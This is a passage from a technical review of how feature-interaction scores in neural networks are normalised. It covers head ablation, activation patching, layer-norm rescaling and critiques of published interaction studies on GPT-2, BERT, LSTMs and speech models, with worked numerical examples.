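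The survey of survival analysis describes H's lack of units as an advantage because it makes comparisons between models possible. The unnormalised score has units, but dividing it by the standard deviation of the model's full prediction would remove them, and all pairs in a model would share the same divisor. Friedman and Popescu use the full prediction in the denominator of a related statistic, which measures how strongly one feature interacts with all the others. If the two pairs in the table belonged to one model with no other effects, the full prediction would have a standard deviation of 3. The important pair would then score 0.33 and the unimportant one 0.01.

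## Interactions between attention heads, neurons and other model parts

Researchers can measure interactions between parts of the network in the same way as interactions between parts of the input. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. To ablate a head, a researcher keeps the input unchanged and replaces the head's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on a different input.

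### What the sign means when one head can replace another

As with tokens, the second difference for heads A and B takes four runs: one with both heads, one without A, one without B and one without either. A common test sentence for language models is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the output is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The table gives invented outputs for four arrangements.

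| Arrangement | Both heads | Without A | Without B | Without both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either head can do the work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The work needs both heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B cancels 70 per cent of A's effect | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |

If two attention heads can each perform the same function, removing one doesn't reduce performance, because the other still performs it. Performance drops only when both are removed, so ablating heads one at a time would make both seem unimportant.

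However, a negative result doesn't prove that one head can replace another. The last row adapts an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), where a later part of the network cancels most of what an earlier part contributes. Ablating each head alone distinguishes the two cases, because removing a suppressing head raises the output while removing a backup head leaves it unchanged.

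Many papers instead report the damage from the joint ablation minus the sum of the separate damages, which reverses the sign. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for a transformer that classifies sprays of particles in physics experiments. For one pair of heads, the joint damage was 0.732 and the separate damages added up to 2.244. The paper interprets the difference, −1.512, as redundancy. But the separate damages average 1.12, so removing both heads did less damage than removing at least one of them alone. The heads may produce similar outputs, as the paper reports, but if either could replace the other, removing only one should have done little damage.

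*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same convention for attention heads and neurons in language models trained on medical tasks. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect fell short of the sum of the separate effects by 1.806, or 23.7 per cent of that sum. The paper calls this ratio unstable and relies on the undivided shortfall, which comes from a single unreplicated measurement. The ratio is also unsuitable for finding backup heads, because if either head can fully replace the other, both separate effects are zero and so is the denominator.

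Interaction scores between heads also depend on the output scale. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in a language model, measures damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones. For pairs of heads, it compares the damage from removing both with the sum of the damage from removing each alone, and it describes three heads as mutually substitutable backups. But for small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If a yes/no model starts at a probability of 0.5 and each of two heads shifts its logit by 0.2, removing one gives a divergence of 0.005 and removing both gives 0.020. The joint damage is twice the sum of 0.010, as if the heads were backups, although their effects on the logit add.

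### Dividing by the gap between a clean and a corrupted prompt

Activation patching uses a second prompt to supply the stand-in. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one head's output copied from the clean run. If LD is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", the normalised effect is

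$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A normalised patching score of 0 means the patch recovered nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. To measure an interaction, one patches A alone, B alone, and both together. The corrupted run's logit difference, which is subtracted in each score, cancels in the second difference. This leaves the raw interaction divided by the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

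| Prompt | Corrupted | A patched | B patched | Both patched | Clean | Gap | Raw interaction | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −0.80 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In both prompts, patching heads A and B together adds 0.4 more to the logit difference than the sum of their separate effects. In prompt 1, this is a tenth of the gap. In prompt 2, each head alone recovers 10 per cent of the gap and the two together recover all of it, so the normalised score of 0.8 fairly describes how the model closes that gap. But the gap in prompt 2 is small, and this accounts for most of the average normalised score of 0.45. Dividing the summed interactions by the summed gaps gives 0.18.

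A researcher should drop prompt 2 if the gap is small because the model can't do the task on the clean prompt or because the corruption failed to change its answer, since there is then hardly any behaviour to recover. They should also drop it if the gap depends heavily on arbitrary choices. If using other Roman landmarks moved the gap between 0.2 and 0.8, the normalised score for the same raw interaction would range from 2 down to 0.5. A prompt with a small but stable gap is worth keeping, especially in a study of prompts on which the model hesitates. Researchers should choose the cut-off for dropping prompts before computing any interactions. The results then apply only to prompts with a clear contrast.

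The code for *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model without attention heads, replaces a gap of exactly zero with 1. This prevents a division error, but a gap of 0.001 still multiplies the score by a thousand. The code also divides by the absolute value of the gap, so that a higher score always means a move towards the correct answer. When the gap is negative, however, the clean run scores −1, so 1 no longer means full recovery.

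One can also patch in the opposite direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions aren't symmetric, because restoring a part tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. For interactions, the direction determines whether the rest of the network runs on the corrupted or the clean prompt, so the same pair is scored in two different contexts. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs doesn't make the two scores interchangeable, because that gap is the same in both directions.

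### Layer normalisation as a source of interaction

A transformer keeps a running sum, the residual stream, to which every head and every block of neurons adds its output. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each layer uses it and again before the model computes its logits. Researchers can fold the other steps of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights, which leaves division by a factor S proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Because S depends on the whole sum, ablating one head changes the scale of every other part's contribution.

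Dividing by the length of the residual stream vector can by itself produce an interaction. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the logit is 10 times the first coordinate divided by the stream's length. Heads A and B each add (1, 0), and the rest of the network adds (2, 3).

| Heads present | Stream | Length | Logit | Logit with the divisor fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (4, 3) | 5.00 | 8.00 | 8 |
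| One | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 7.07 | 6 |
| Neither | (2, 3) | 3.61 | 5.55 | 4 |

The heads write independently of each other, yet the second difference is about −0.6. Removing one head lowers the output by 0.93 and removing both lowers it by 2.45, the same pattern as for backup heads. The interaction is zero when the divisor is fixed at its value in the full run.

Rushing and Nanda give a formula for a head in the last layer. If S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution to the logit, then

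$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

In the example, removing one head changes its direct contribution by −2. The smaller divisor enlarges this change to −2.36 but also increases the existing logit of 8 by 1.43, so the net change is only −0.93.

They measured the effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model, by ablating one head and examining the 2 per cent of tokens on which it contributed most. The factor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, on 99 per cent when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across several models, they estimate that layer normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because the fractions were so erratic that they had to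 limit each one to between 0 and 100 per cent.

Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation factors during ablation or avoiding zero ablation. For interactions, freezing means using the factors from the full run in all four runs. Comparing each pair's scores with and without freezing shows how much of the interaction comes from the rescaling. Two heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M are a useful check, because the final layer normalisation is the only later step that can make them interact. With its factor frozen, their interaction in the logits should be exactly zero.

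The rescaling also affects scores computed from internal activations. The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, so an interaction vector of length 1 might be a tenth of the stream's length in an early layer and a hundredth in a late one. Dividing by the stream's length at the same layer and token is better justified here than for logits, because the next layer does nearly the same division before using the stream. The result still describes only the input to that layer, and later layers may amplify the interaction or make no use of it.

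### Recent measurements in language models

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, studied ten heads of GPT-2 on the task with John and Mary. They ran all 1,024 combinations of ablated and intact heads, replacing the output of each ablated head with its average. Each pair of heads therefore has 256 contexts, one for each combination of the other eight. For each pair, they report the largest positive second difference across these contexts as synergy and the size of the largest negative one as redundancy, rather than averaging over the contexts. Both scores are in units of logit difference and are not normalised.

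The strongest synergy, 0.383 on average, was between induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and heads that suppress the repeated name. The strongest redundancy, 0.226, was between an induction head and a head that detects duplicate tokens. One head had an effect of −0.05 on its own but raised the logit difference by 0.53 in its most favourable context. For both kinds of head with several same-role pairs, the averages in one table show more synergy than redundancy, although the table's caption describes same-role pairs as mainly redundant.

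The scores share a unit, so they are easy to compare within this experiment. They would be harder to compare with scores from an experiment on more heads. Adding an eleventh head keeps all the old contexts and adds new ones, so the largest value for a pair can rise but not fall.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, use a normaliser that works for each prompt separately. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed random subsets, 384 in all. They fitted an additive model to 256 of the resulting outputs and tested it on the other 128. Their score is

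$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{mean squared error of the additive model}}{\text{variance of the output over the subsets}}$$

Multiplying every output for a prompt by a constant, or adding a constant to every output, leaves this ratio unchanged. But squaring makes interactions look small. If two features each add 1 to the output alone but 3 together, their interaction is as large as either separate effect, yet the best additive model has a score of only 0.05.

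The study covers three models and six tasks. The median score for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B was 0.022, compared with 0.120 when the authors replaced the learned features with random rotations of them. Adding terms for pairs improved the predicted ranking of feature combinations in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Interactions were much stronger when the authors steered Llama-3.1 8B's answers by adding 16 features. The additive model then left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the model with pairs left 39 per cent. These figures also include fitting error, so they would change somewhat with the number of subsets.

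In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied 96 heads at a time, from three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions under 5,000 random ablations and fitted decision trees to predict it. They then used the trees to extract a coefficient for each combination of heads, and reported the squared coefficients as shares of a total. The share for interactions between heads in the same layer was markedly higher in deeper layers. Because these are shares, the increase may reflect stronger interactions or only weaker effects of individual heads.

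Part of the within-layer share may also come from the ablation procedure. Butler and colleagues zeroed the removed heads and multiplied the layer's remaining output by the inverse of the proportion of heads kept. The factor is 2 when 16 of 32 heads are kept and 2.13 when 15 are kept. Removing that one extra head therefore amplifies the others kept in its layer by about 7 per cent, so their effects depend on whether it is removed. The procedure was the same in every layer, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase with depth.

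Other work uses similar methods but scores only single heads. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) computes Shapley values for attention heads in multilingual models and uses them to choose heads to remove. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) applies the approach to the 144 heads of BERT and of RoBERTa, a related model, on 67 grammatical constructions. It rescales the resulting vectors and groups constructions that rely on similar heads. But Shapley values don't show how two heads depend on each other. In the first table of this section, A and B each get a Shapley value of 0.5 both when either head is enough and when both are needed, although the second difference is −1 in the first case and +1 in the other.

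Single-head scores may be enough for finding a few important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates them from random ablations and leaves out interactions. On mathematics problems, it performed about as well with 300 evaluations across 1,024 heads as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations across 96, though ProxySPEX was limited to a tenth of its original number of evaluations. Random ablations can also reveal backup heads, because some runs remove the substitute. But when two heads both score highly, a researcher can't tell from the scores whether the network could safely lose one of them.

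## Published results and how far they depend on the normalisation

Most linguistic claims based on norm-scaled interaction scores come from the LSTM study by Saphra and Lopez and the work of Singhvi and colleagues on GPT-2, BERT and a speech model. Their comparisons of near and distant words within one model would probably still hold with another normaliser, but the comparison of GPT-2 with BERT could easily change. The published figures are not enough to tell whether the claims about grammar depend on the normaliser.

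### Grammar in an LSTM

Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and computed DI for pairs of words in a corpus of English with annotated dependency trees. They expected DI to be higher for words that are close in the tree. Because such words also tend to be close together in the sentence, and DI falls as words move apart, they compared only pairs that were the same number of words apart. In their example "Socrates asked the student trick questions", both neighbours of "trick" are one word away, but "questions" is one link away in the tree and "student" is three.

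At a fixed word distance, mean DI generally fell as the number of links grew. The trend held for both open and closed word classes and was clearest for words far apart. Saphra and Lopez plot averages, each over at least 100 pairs, and give no correlation coefficient.

DI could fall with syntactic distance because the interaction shrinks or because the joint contribution grows. Suppose the interaction has length 1 at every distance, while the joint contribution has length 2 for words one link apart and 4 for words three links apart. DI then falls from 0.5 to 0.25 although the interaction is constant. The joint contribution could be smaller for directly linked pairs if they more often include a word that contributes little, such as "the" in "the student". The plots separate the word classes but show only DI, so a reader can't tell whether the interaction itself also falls.

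Saphra and Lopez also used DI to compare networks. They generated sequences of random symbols in which an opening symbol predicted a closing symbol a fixed number of places later, as "either" predicts "or". One network was trained on data in which the phrases between the two symbols also appeared often elsewhere, and the other on data in which those phrases appeared only between the two symbols. DI between the opening symbol and the phrase was much higher in the first network, and it rose during training. They concluded that LSTMs learn long-range relations by building on short phrases they have already learned.

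Hidden states can differ in scale between networks and between stages of training, and DI may not fully correct for this. Saphra and Lopez also took a measurement that doesn't use a norm. They computed the probability of the closing symbol from the opening symbol alone, then added the phrase one symbol at a time. The opening symbol alone gave a high probability when the phrase was unfamiliar, but when it was familiar, the probability rose substantially with each added symbol. This makes the conclusion that the network relies on the phrase more secure, because DI's denominator can't have affected the result.

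### Grammar in GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi and colleagues asked the same question of two transformers, using text from wikitext-2 and an automatic parser. They grouped token pairs by the distance between the two tokens and the distance from the pair to the token the model predicts. Within each combination of distances, which they call a cell, they computed the rank correlation between syntactic distance and interaction score. A negative correlation means that grammatically closer tokens interact more. They reported a cell only if its correlation was significant at the 5 per cent level and it contained at least one directly linked pair, and they left out syntactic distances with fewer than 50 pairs.

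| Version | Maximum length | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 tokens | Significant correlations all negative, but weaker than in BERT | Significant correlations all negative, strongest for distant pairs |
| 2025 | 20 tokens | Negative in all 15 reported cells, from −0.05 to −0.09 | Negative in five reported cells and positive in five, from −0.09 to +0.04 |

In the introduction to the 2024 version, Singhvi and colleagues reported a strong link between interaction and syntactic closeness in BERT but not in GPT-2. In the introduction to the 2025 version, they reported it in GPT-2 but not in BERT. An earlier abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, agrees with the 2024 version that masked models such as BERT rely more on syntax.

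The results sections contradict each other less than the introductions do. GPT-2's significant correlations were negative both times, but BERT went from consistently negative correlations to an even mix of signs.

The 2025 correlations are also weaker than the word "strong" suggests. Squaring −0.09 gives 0.008, so syntactic distance accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the ranks. Correlations this small are significant only in large samples, and one of 0.02, the value in two of BERT's cells, needs nearly 10,000 pairs. The usual test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from one sentence share words and often share an output norm. If Singhvi and colleagues used that test, some of the weakest correlations may not be significant.

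### What could have caused the reversal

Both versions use the same models, text collection, softmax and normalising formula. The formula by itself therefore can't explain the reversal.

The most visible change is the length of the input. The STII's average context contains 16 of the other 48 tokens in a 50-token input, but only 6 of the other 18 in a 20-token one. The shorter limit also leaves BERT with fewer words to the right of the token it predicts. GPT-2 never uses those words. If sentences were parsed before they were cut, two remaining words may be linked through a verb that the model never received, but neither version gives the order of parsing and cutting.

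The estimation method may also have changed. In the 2025 version, Singhvi and colleagues describe Monte Carlo permutation sampling, which estimates the index from random orderings of the tokens. The 2024 version does not describe sampling, but an exact calculation for 50 tokens would take about 10¹⁵ runs of the network, so they must have used some approximation. The 2024 version uses the padding token in place of words, while the 2025 version does not specify a replacement for text. The weights in the first equation also differ, although permutation sampling produces the correct weights without using that equation. Singhvi and colleagues may also have corrected the code.

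None of these explanations has been established, and the 2025 version doesn't discuss the earlier result. Both versions interpret their findings with nearly the same argument, that interaction offers a syntactic alternative to the way autoregressive models encode distance. Since this argument fits both results, it gives no reason to prefer either.

The normaliser may still have affected the results, because the same formula can produce different denominators for different inputs. A model given less text is usually less certain of its prediction, and the norm of its probabilities is smaller. Differences in the norm between sentences then affect the pooled ranks.

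Dividing by the norm could easily produce correlations of this size even if the undivided interactions had no relation to syntactic distance. Suppose the logarithm of the norm has half the standard deviation of the logarithm of the score. On the log scale, a correlation of only 0.14 between norm and syntactic distance would then give a correlation of −0.07 between score and distance, which is a typical value for GPT-2. Nobody has reported how the norm varies with syntactic distance in these data, so it is not known whether this explains the correlations.

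### Whether BERT is more linear than GPT-2

In both versions, interaction scores fall steadily as the two tokens move apart and as the predicted token moves away from them. In 2025, Singhvi and colleagues plotted average scores of about 0.48 to 0.62 for GPT-2 and 0.21 to 0.28 for BERT. In each model, the lowest average is roughly a quarter below the highest.

The choice of normaliser probably has little effect on this decline, because dividing by the output norm keeps the order of pairs within one prediction. It could affect averages over many predictions more, but the denominator is unlikely to have created the same smooth decline in two different networks.

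The difference in level between the models is much less reliable. In 2024, Singhvi and colleagues concluded from it that BERT is more linear. The 2025 version still shows the gap but omits that conclusion.

A difference in confidence could produce the whole gap between the BERT and GPT-2 scores. BERT uses the words on both sides of the token it predicts, which often makes the prediction easier. If a typical probability vector had a norm of 0.6 in BERT and 0.3 in GPT-2, the same raw interaction of 0.15 would give scores of 0.25 and 0.50. These norms are invented, but the resulting scores are close to the published ones.

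The stand-in probably also disturbed the two networks differently. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) note in *Normalized AOPC* that GPT-2 supports neither padding nor mask tokens, so they replaced words in its input with the end-of-sequence token, which separates documents in GPT-2's training data. If Singhvi and colleagues did the same, every ablation inserted a boundary between texts into GPT-2's input. BERT has its own padding token, which does not mark such a boundary.

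Sampling error can raise the scores too, because the norm of an estimated interaction includes the error. If the true interaction vector has length 0.3 and the error has length 0.4 at a right angle to it, the estimate has length 0.5. Neither version gives the number of samples or the size of the error, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-2's scores are more inflated than BERT's.

Linearity in the usual sense depends on the size of interactions relative to separate effects, so even exact scores would not measure it. Suppose two networks both have an output norm of 1. In network P, removing either of two words changes the output by 0.4, and the interaction is 0.2. In network Q, removing either word changes the output by 0.1, and the interaction is also 0.1. Dividing by the output norm gives P a score of 0.2 and Q a score of 0.1, which makes Q look more linear. But P's interaction is half the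 size of each separate effect, while Q's is the same size as each, so Q is less linear in the usual sense.

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) uses a divisor closer to this sense of linearity. To compare stages of training, it divides interactions by the summed absolute effects of single features, averaged over inputs. This is meant to remove the effect of outputs growing during training, but the same ratio would suit a claim that one network is more linear than another. Using it might reduce or reverse the gap between GPT-2 and BERT.

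Comparing networks is easier when they all predict the same quantity. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) averages the absolute second differences for each of several models that predict the same targets in standardised units, and treats the averages as comparable within one dataset. This is reasonable because a score of 0.3 means the same change in the same prediction for every model. GPT-2 and BERT predict different tokens from different parts of the sentence, so no choice of units would make their scores comparable in this way.

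### Idioms

Singhvi and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find two kinds of multiword expression. The words in a strong expression, such as "close call", lose their ordinary meanings. Weak expressions, such as "near miss", are made of words that often occur together but keep their ordinary meanings. If a model treats idioms as units, pairs within strong expressions should have the highest interaction scores.

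In the 2025 version, pairs from strong expressions scored above pairs from weak ones in both GPT-2 and BERT, and both kinds scored above the average pair at the same distances. The effect was larger when the predicted token was nearby. The gap between strong and weak expressions is the most informative result, because frequent co-occurrence can't easily explain it.

The effect has the same direction in the earlier versions, but the details differ. The abstract of *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution* describes a weaker effect in masked models than in autoregressive ones. In the 2024 version, BERT showed the effect at all distances, while GPT-2 showed it only when the tokens were further apart and further from the prediction.

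The denominator could raise or lower the result, since idiomatic pairs and average pairs mostly come from different predictions. After "kick the", a model that has learned the idiom will probably predict "bucket" confidently. The norm is then large and the division lowers the score, so the published effect would be too small. The word after a complete idiom may be harder to predict, which would make the norm small and raise the score. With a raw interaction of 0.2, norms of 0.5 and 0.25 give scores of 0.4 and 0.8, about the range that the GPT-2 plot covers.

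Still, the idiom result is the most credible of the findings on text. It appears in some form in both models and in all three accounts of the work. A fault in the denominator could produce the order reported in 2025 only if it affected strong expressions more than weak ones.

### Speech sounds and images

The consonants around a vowel strongly affect its sound because they shape the position of the mouth. Singhvi and colleagues therefore expected a speech model to combine sounds more strongly where a consonant meets a vowel than where two consonants meet. They tested this in wav2vec 2.0, a speech recognition network, on 198 recordings totalling about 20 minutes. They scored neighbouring stretches of audio near each boundary between sounds.

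Scores were higher at boundaries between consonants and vowels, and the plotted values ranged from roughly 0.03 to 0.05. The method description calls each value an average over a time interval, but the printed formula is a sum, which would grow with the number of pairs in the interval. The plotted scores stay in this narrow range for intervals from 0.04 to 0.1 seconds, so they are probably averages. The 2024 version also found higher scores at these boundaries, using a different program to align the audio with its speech sounds.

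Consonants pronounced with a more open mouth, such as [j] in "universe", tended to score higher than stops such as [p]. Voiced consonants also tended to score higher than their unvoiced counterparts, though [s] and [z] were nearly equal. In the 2024 version, [w] scored unusually low for such an open sound.

Neither version makes clear whether the output norm covers the whole recording or only the output at one moment, and the effect of the normaliser depends on which it is. If the norm covers the whole recording, all pairs in that recording share it, so dividing by it can't create a difference between sounds within the recording. The norm may vary with the sound if it covers only one moment. The colour scale for consonants runs from about 0.028 to 0.040, so if the norm were 30 per cent smaller for open consonants, that alone could produce the whole range from equal raw interactions.

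The experiments on image classifiers appear only in the 2024 version. Singhvi and colleagues repeated them with two stand-ins, black pixels and pixels of average colour, and got similar results. They don't report a similar check for the normaliser.

### Rescaling a measure of faithfulness

Research on single-feature scores shows directly that normalisation can change how models compare. Edin and colleagues studied a common test of faithfulness, which is how accurately a set of scores reflects what the model relies on. The test removes features one at a time in order of their scores and averages the resulting drops in output to give the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If the highest-scoring features are removed first, a large AOPC is supposed to indicate faithful scores.

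The AOPC also depends on how the model uses its features, even when the scores are perfectly faithful. Edin and colleagues compare two additive models with four features and a full output of 1. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing them one at a time, largest first, gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in the first model, averaging 0.75, and 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 in the second, averaging 0.9.

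Interactions between features also affect the highest possible AOPC. If either of two features is enough for part of the output, removing one changes nothing, so the highest possible AOPC is low. It is 0.6 in an example with four features. If the model needs both features, removing one is enough to lose that whole part of the output, and the highest possible AOPC in a similar example is 0.925.

Their correction finds the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could give for a particular model and input, then rescales the observed value:

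$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

The limits differed considerably between real networks. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the upper limit on AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on reviews like those in the test. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible score for the RoBERTa model but far below it for the BERT model.

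Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight scoring methods on five datasets. They compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for rankings of scoring methods within a model, and from 0.25 to 1.0 for rankings of models. The correlations for models were lower in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was one form of the test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where normalisation didn't change the ranking of models.

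Rescaling can change the rankings of methods slightly because each input has its own limits. It keeps the methods in the same order for any single input, but the average over inputs then gives more weight to inputs whose limits are close together. Rankings of models can change much more because the limits also differ between models. The paper lists eleven studies that compared the AOPC of different models without such rescaling, and it questions their conclusions.

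Some differences between models remained after the rescaling. On longer reviews, the best scoring method reached a normalised AOPC of 0.75 for one BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews.

These results are a reason to trust the gap between GPT-2 and BERT less than a difference within either model. They concern single-feature scores, though, so they don't show that the gap would disappear. The correction can't be applied directly to norm-scaled interaction scores, because those have no fixed upper limit and reordering the features doesn't produce one.

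### Studies that change only the normaliser

No published study appears to have applied several normalisers to the same set of interactions from a neural network and compared the conclusions. The closest evidence comes from decision trees. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) ranks pairs of features in the same fitted XGBoost models with and without the denominator of Friedman and Popescu's H². Leaving out the denominator raised the share of true interactions among the 15 highest-ranked pairs from 0.48 to 0.88, about as high as the 0.87 of a score designed for trees.

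The models were identical in both rankings, so only the denominator caused the difference. This result is more relevant to DI than to the scores of Singhvi and colleagues, because DI also has a different denominator for each pair. The same kind of reordering could affect DI's relation to syntactic distance.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, varied the interaction method instead of the normaliser. They trained networks to recognise an artificial language perfectly, so they knew in advance which grammatical rules determined the correct answers. Some methods recovered the rules, but only in particular configurations. A finding about grammar can therefore depend on how a researcher measures interactions, even before normalising the scores.

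## Testing whether a normalised comparison holds

Most checks on a normalised comparison need only a table with one row per pair of features. Each row needs the raw interaction score, the output norm of the input, and the property under study, such as syntactic distance. The check for sampling error also needs repeated estimates of the scores.

### The slope of score against norm

Dividing by the output norm removes the effect of scale only if interactions grow in proportion to the norm, so that the typical raw score doubles when the norm doubles. To test this, one regresses the logarithm of the raw score s on the logarithm of the norm n:

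$$\log s = a + b \log n \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log\frac{s}{n} = a + (b-1)\log n$$

The normalised score is unrelated to the norm only if the slope b is 1. In the six invented inputs below, the raw score is 0.1 times the square root of the norm, so b is 0.5.

| Syntactic distance | Output norm | Raw score | Raw score ÷ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
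| 3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.0125 |

The input with a norm of 64 gets an eighth of the normalised score of the input with a norm of 1, although each has the raw score typical for its norm. The ratio still correctly measures the interaction relative to the output, but it would be a mistake to attribute the low score to the particular words in that input, because every input with a large norm scores low.

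The larger the effect under study, the further the slope can be from 1. Between two inputs whose norms differ tenfold, a slope of 0.9 leaves a spurious factor of 1.26 in the normalised scores, and a slope of 0.5 leaves a factor of 3.2. A factor of 1.26 would hardly matter to a study in which idioms score three times as high as other phrases, but it could account for a difference of 20 per cent.

A normalised comparison holds only if the relation between score and norm is a straight line through zero. Physiologists have known about the problem of non-zero intercepts since at least 1949. *Mathematical Model for the Contribution of Individual Organs to Non-Zero Y-Intercepts* explains it for energy expenditure, which usually follows a line a + b × mass with a positive a. Dividing by mass gives b + a/mass, so heavier people seem to have a slower metabolism than lighter ones.

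The error can even reverse a comparison. Oestereicher, da Silva-Buttkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis*, simulated two groups in which y = 30 + 1.5x, apart from noise. The average of x is 35 in the first group and 30 in the second, so the average of y is 82.5 in the first and 75 in the second. Dividing y by x gives about 2.36 and 2.50, so the group with the larger values has the smaller ratio.

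They also ran the slope test on more than 25,000 healthy laboratory mice, whose heart weight researchers routinely divide by body weight. The slope was about 0.38 for females and 0.39 for males, far below 1. Each slope pools younger and older mice, but the relation between heart and body weight differed with age, and among older males the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Someone comparing idioms with other phrases should therefore fit the slope within each group as well as for all inputs together.

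All pairs in an input share one norm, so the regression should use one point per input, such as the average raw score. Counting every pair separately would make the slope look more precise than it is. With 100 inputs and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the log norms and 1 in the residuals, the 95 per cent interval extends about 0.4 on either side of the slope, so an estimated slope of 0.8 would have an interval from 0.4 to 1.2. With 2,500 inputs, the margin shrinks to 0.08.

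When the outputs are probabilities, the slope may even be negative, because nearly certain predictions have large norms but often small raw scores. Dividing by the norm would then enlarge a difference already present in the raw scores.

### Correlations that the denominator creates

In 1897 the statistician Karl Pearson showed that dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity makes the results correlated. Suppose two word pairs occur in every sentence of a dataset. Their raw scores and the output norm are each 1 or 2, and all eight combinations are equally common, so the three quantities are uncorrelated. When the norm is 1, both normalised scores average 1.5, and when it is 2, both average 0.75. The normalised scores therefore tend to be high or low together, with a correlation of 0.47.

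*An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives Pearson's approximation for the general case. If v is the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its mean, the correlation between x/z and y/z is

$$r \approx \frac{v_z^2}{\sqrt{(v_x^2+v_z^2)(v_y^2+v_z^2)}}$$

Dividing two uncorrelated scores by the same quantity gives them a correlation of 0.5 when all three quantities vary equally. The correlation falls to 0.2 when the denominator varies half as much as the numerators and rises to 0.8 when it varies twice as much. Someone who validates a new interaction index by correlating it with the STII, after dividing both by the output norm, can therefore find agreement between two unrelated indices.

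The same problem arises when a ratio is correlated with its own denominator, a case that Brett (2004) discusses together with Pearson's. If the score and norm are independent and their logarithms have equal variance, the log of the normalised score has a correlation of −0.71 with the log of the norm. Anything closely related to the norm, such as the model's confidence, will show a weaker version of this correlation. The link between loss and interaction in the 2024 version of Singhvi and colleagues' work could result from this effect.

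Malerba and Marshall (2021), in *Larger cells have relatively smaller nuclei across the Tree of Life*, avoided the problem when they tested the old belief that the nucleus takes up a constant share of a cell. They fitted nucleus volume against cell volume on logarithmic scales and used the slope to work out how the ratio changes with cell volume. Within most species, a tenfold increase in cell volume went with a 2.4- to 5.1-fold increase in nucleus volume. The corresponding slopes, 0.38 to 0.71, are below 1, so the ratio falls as cells grow.

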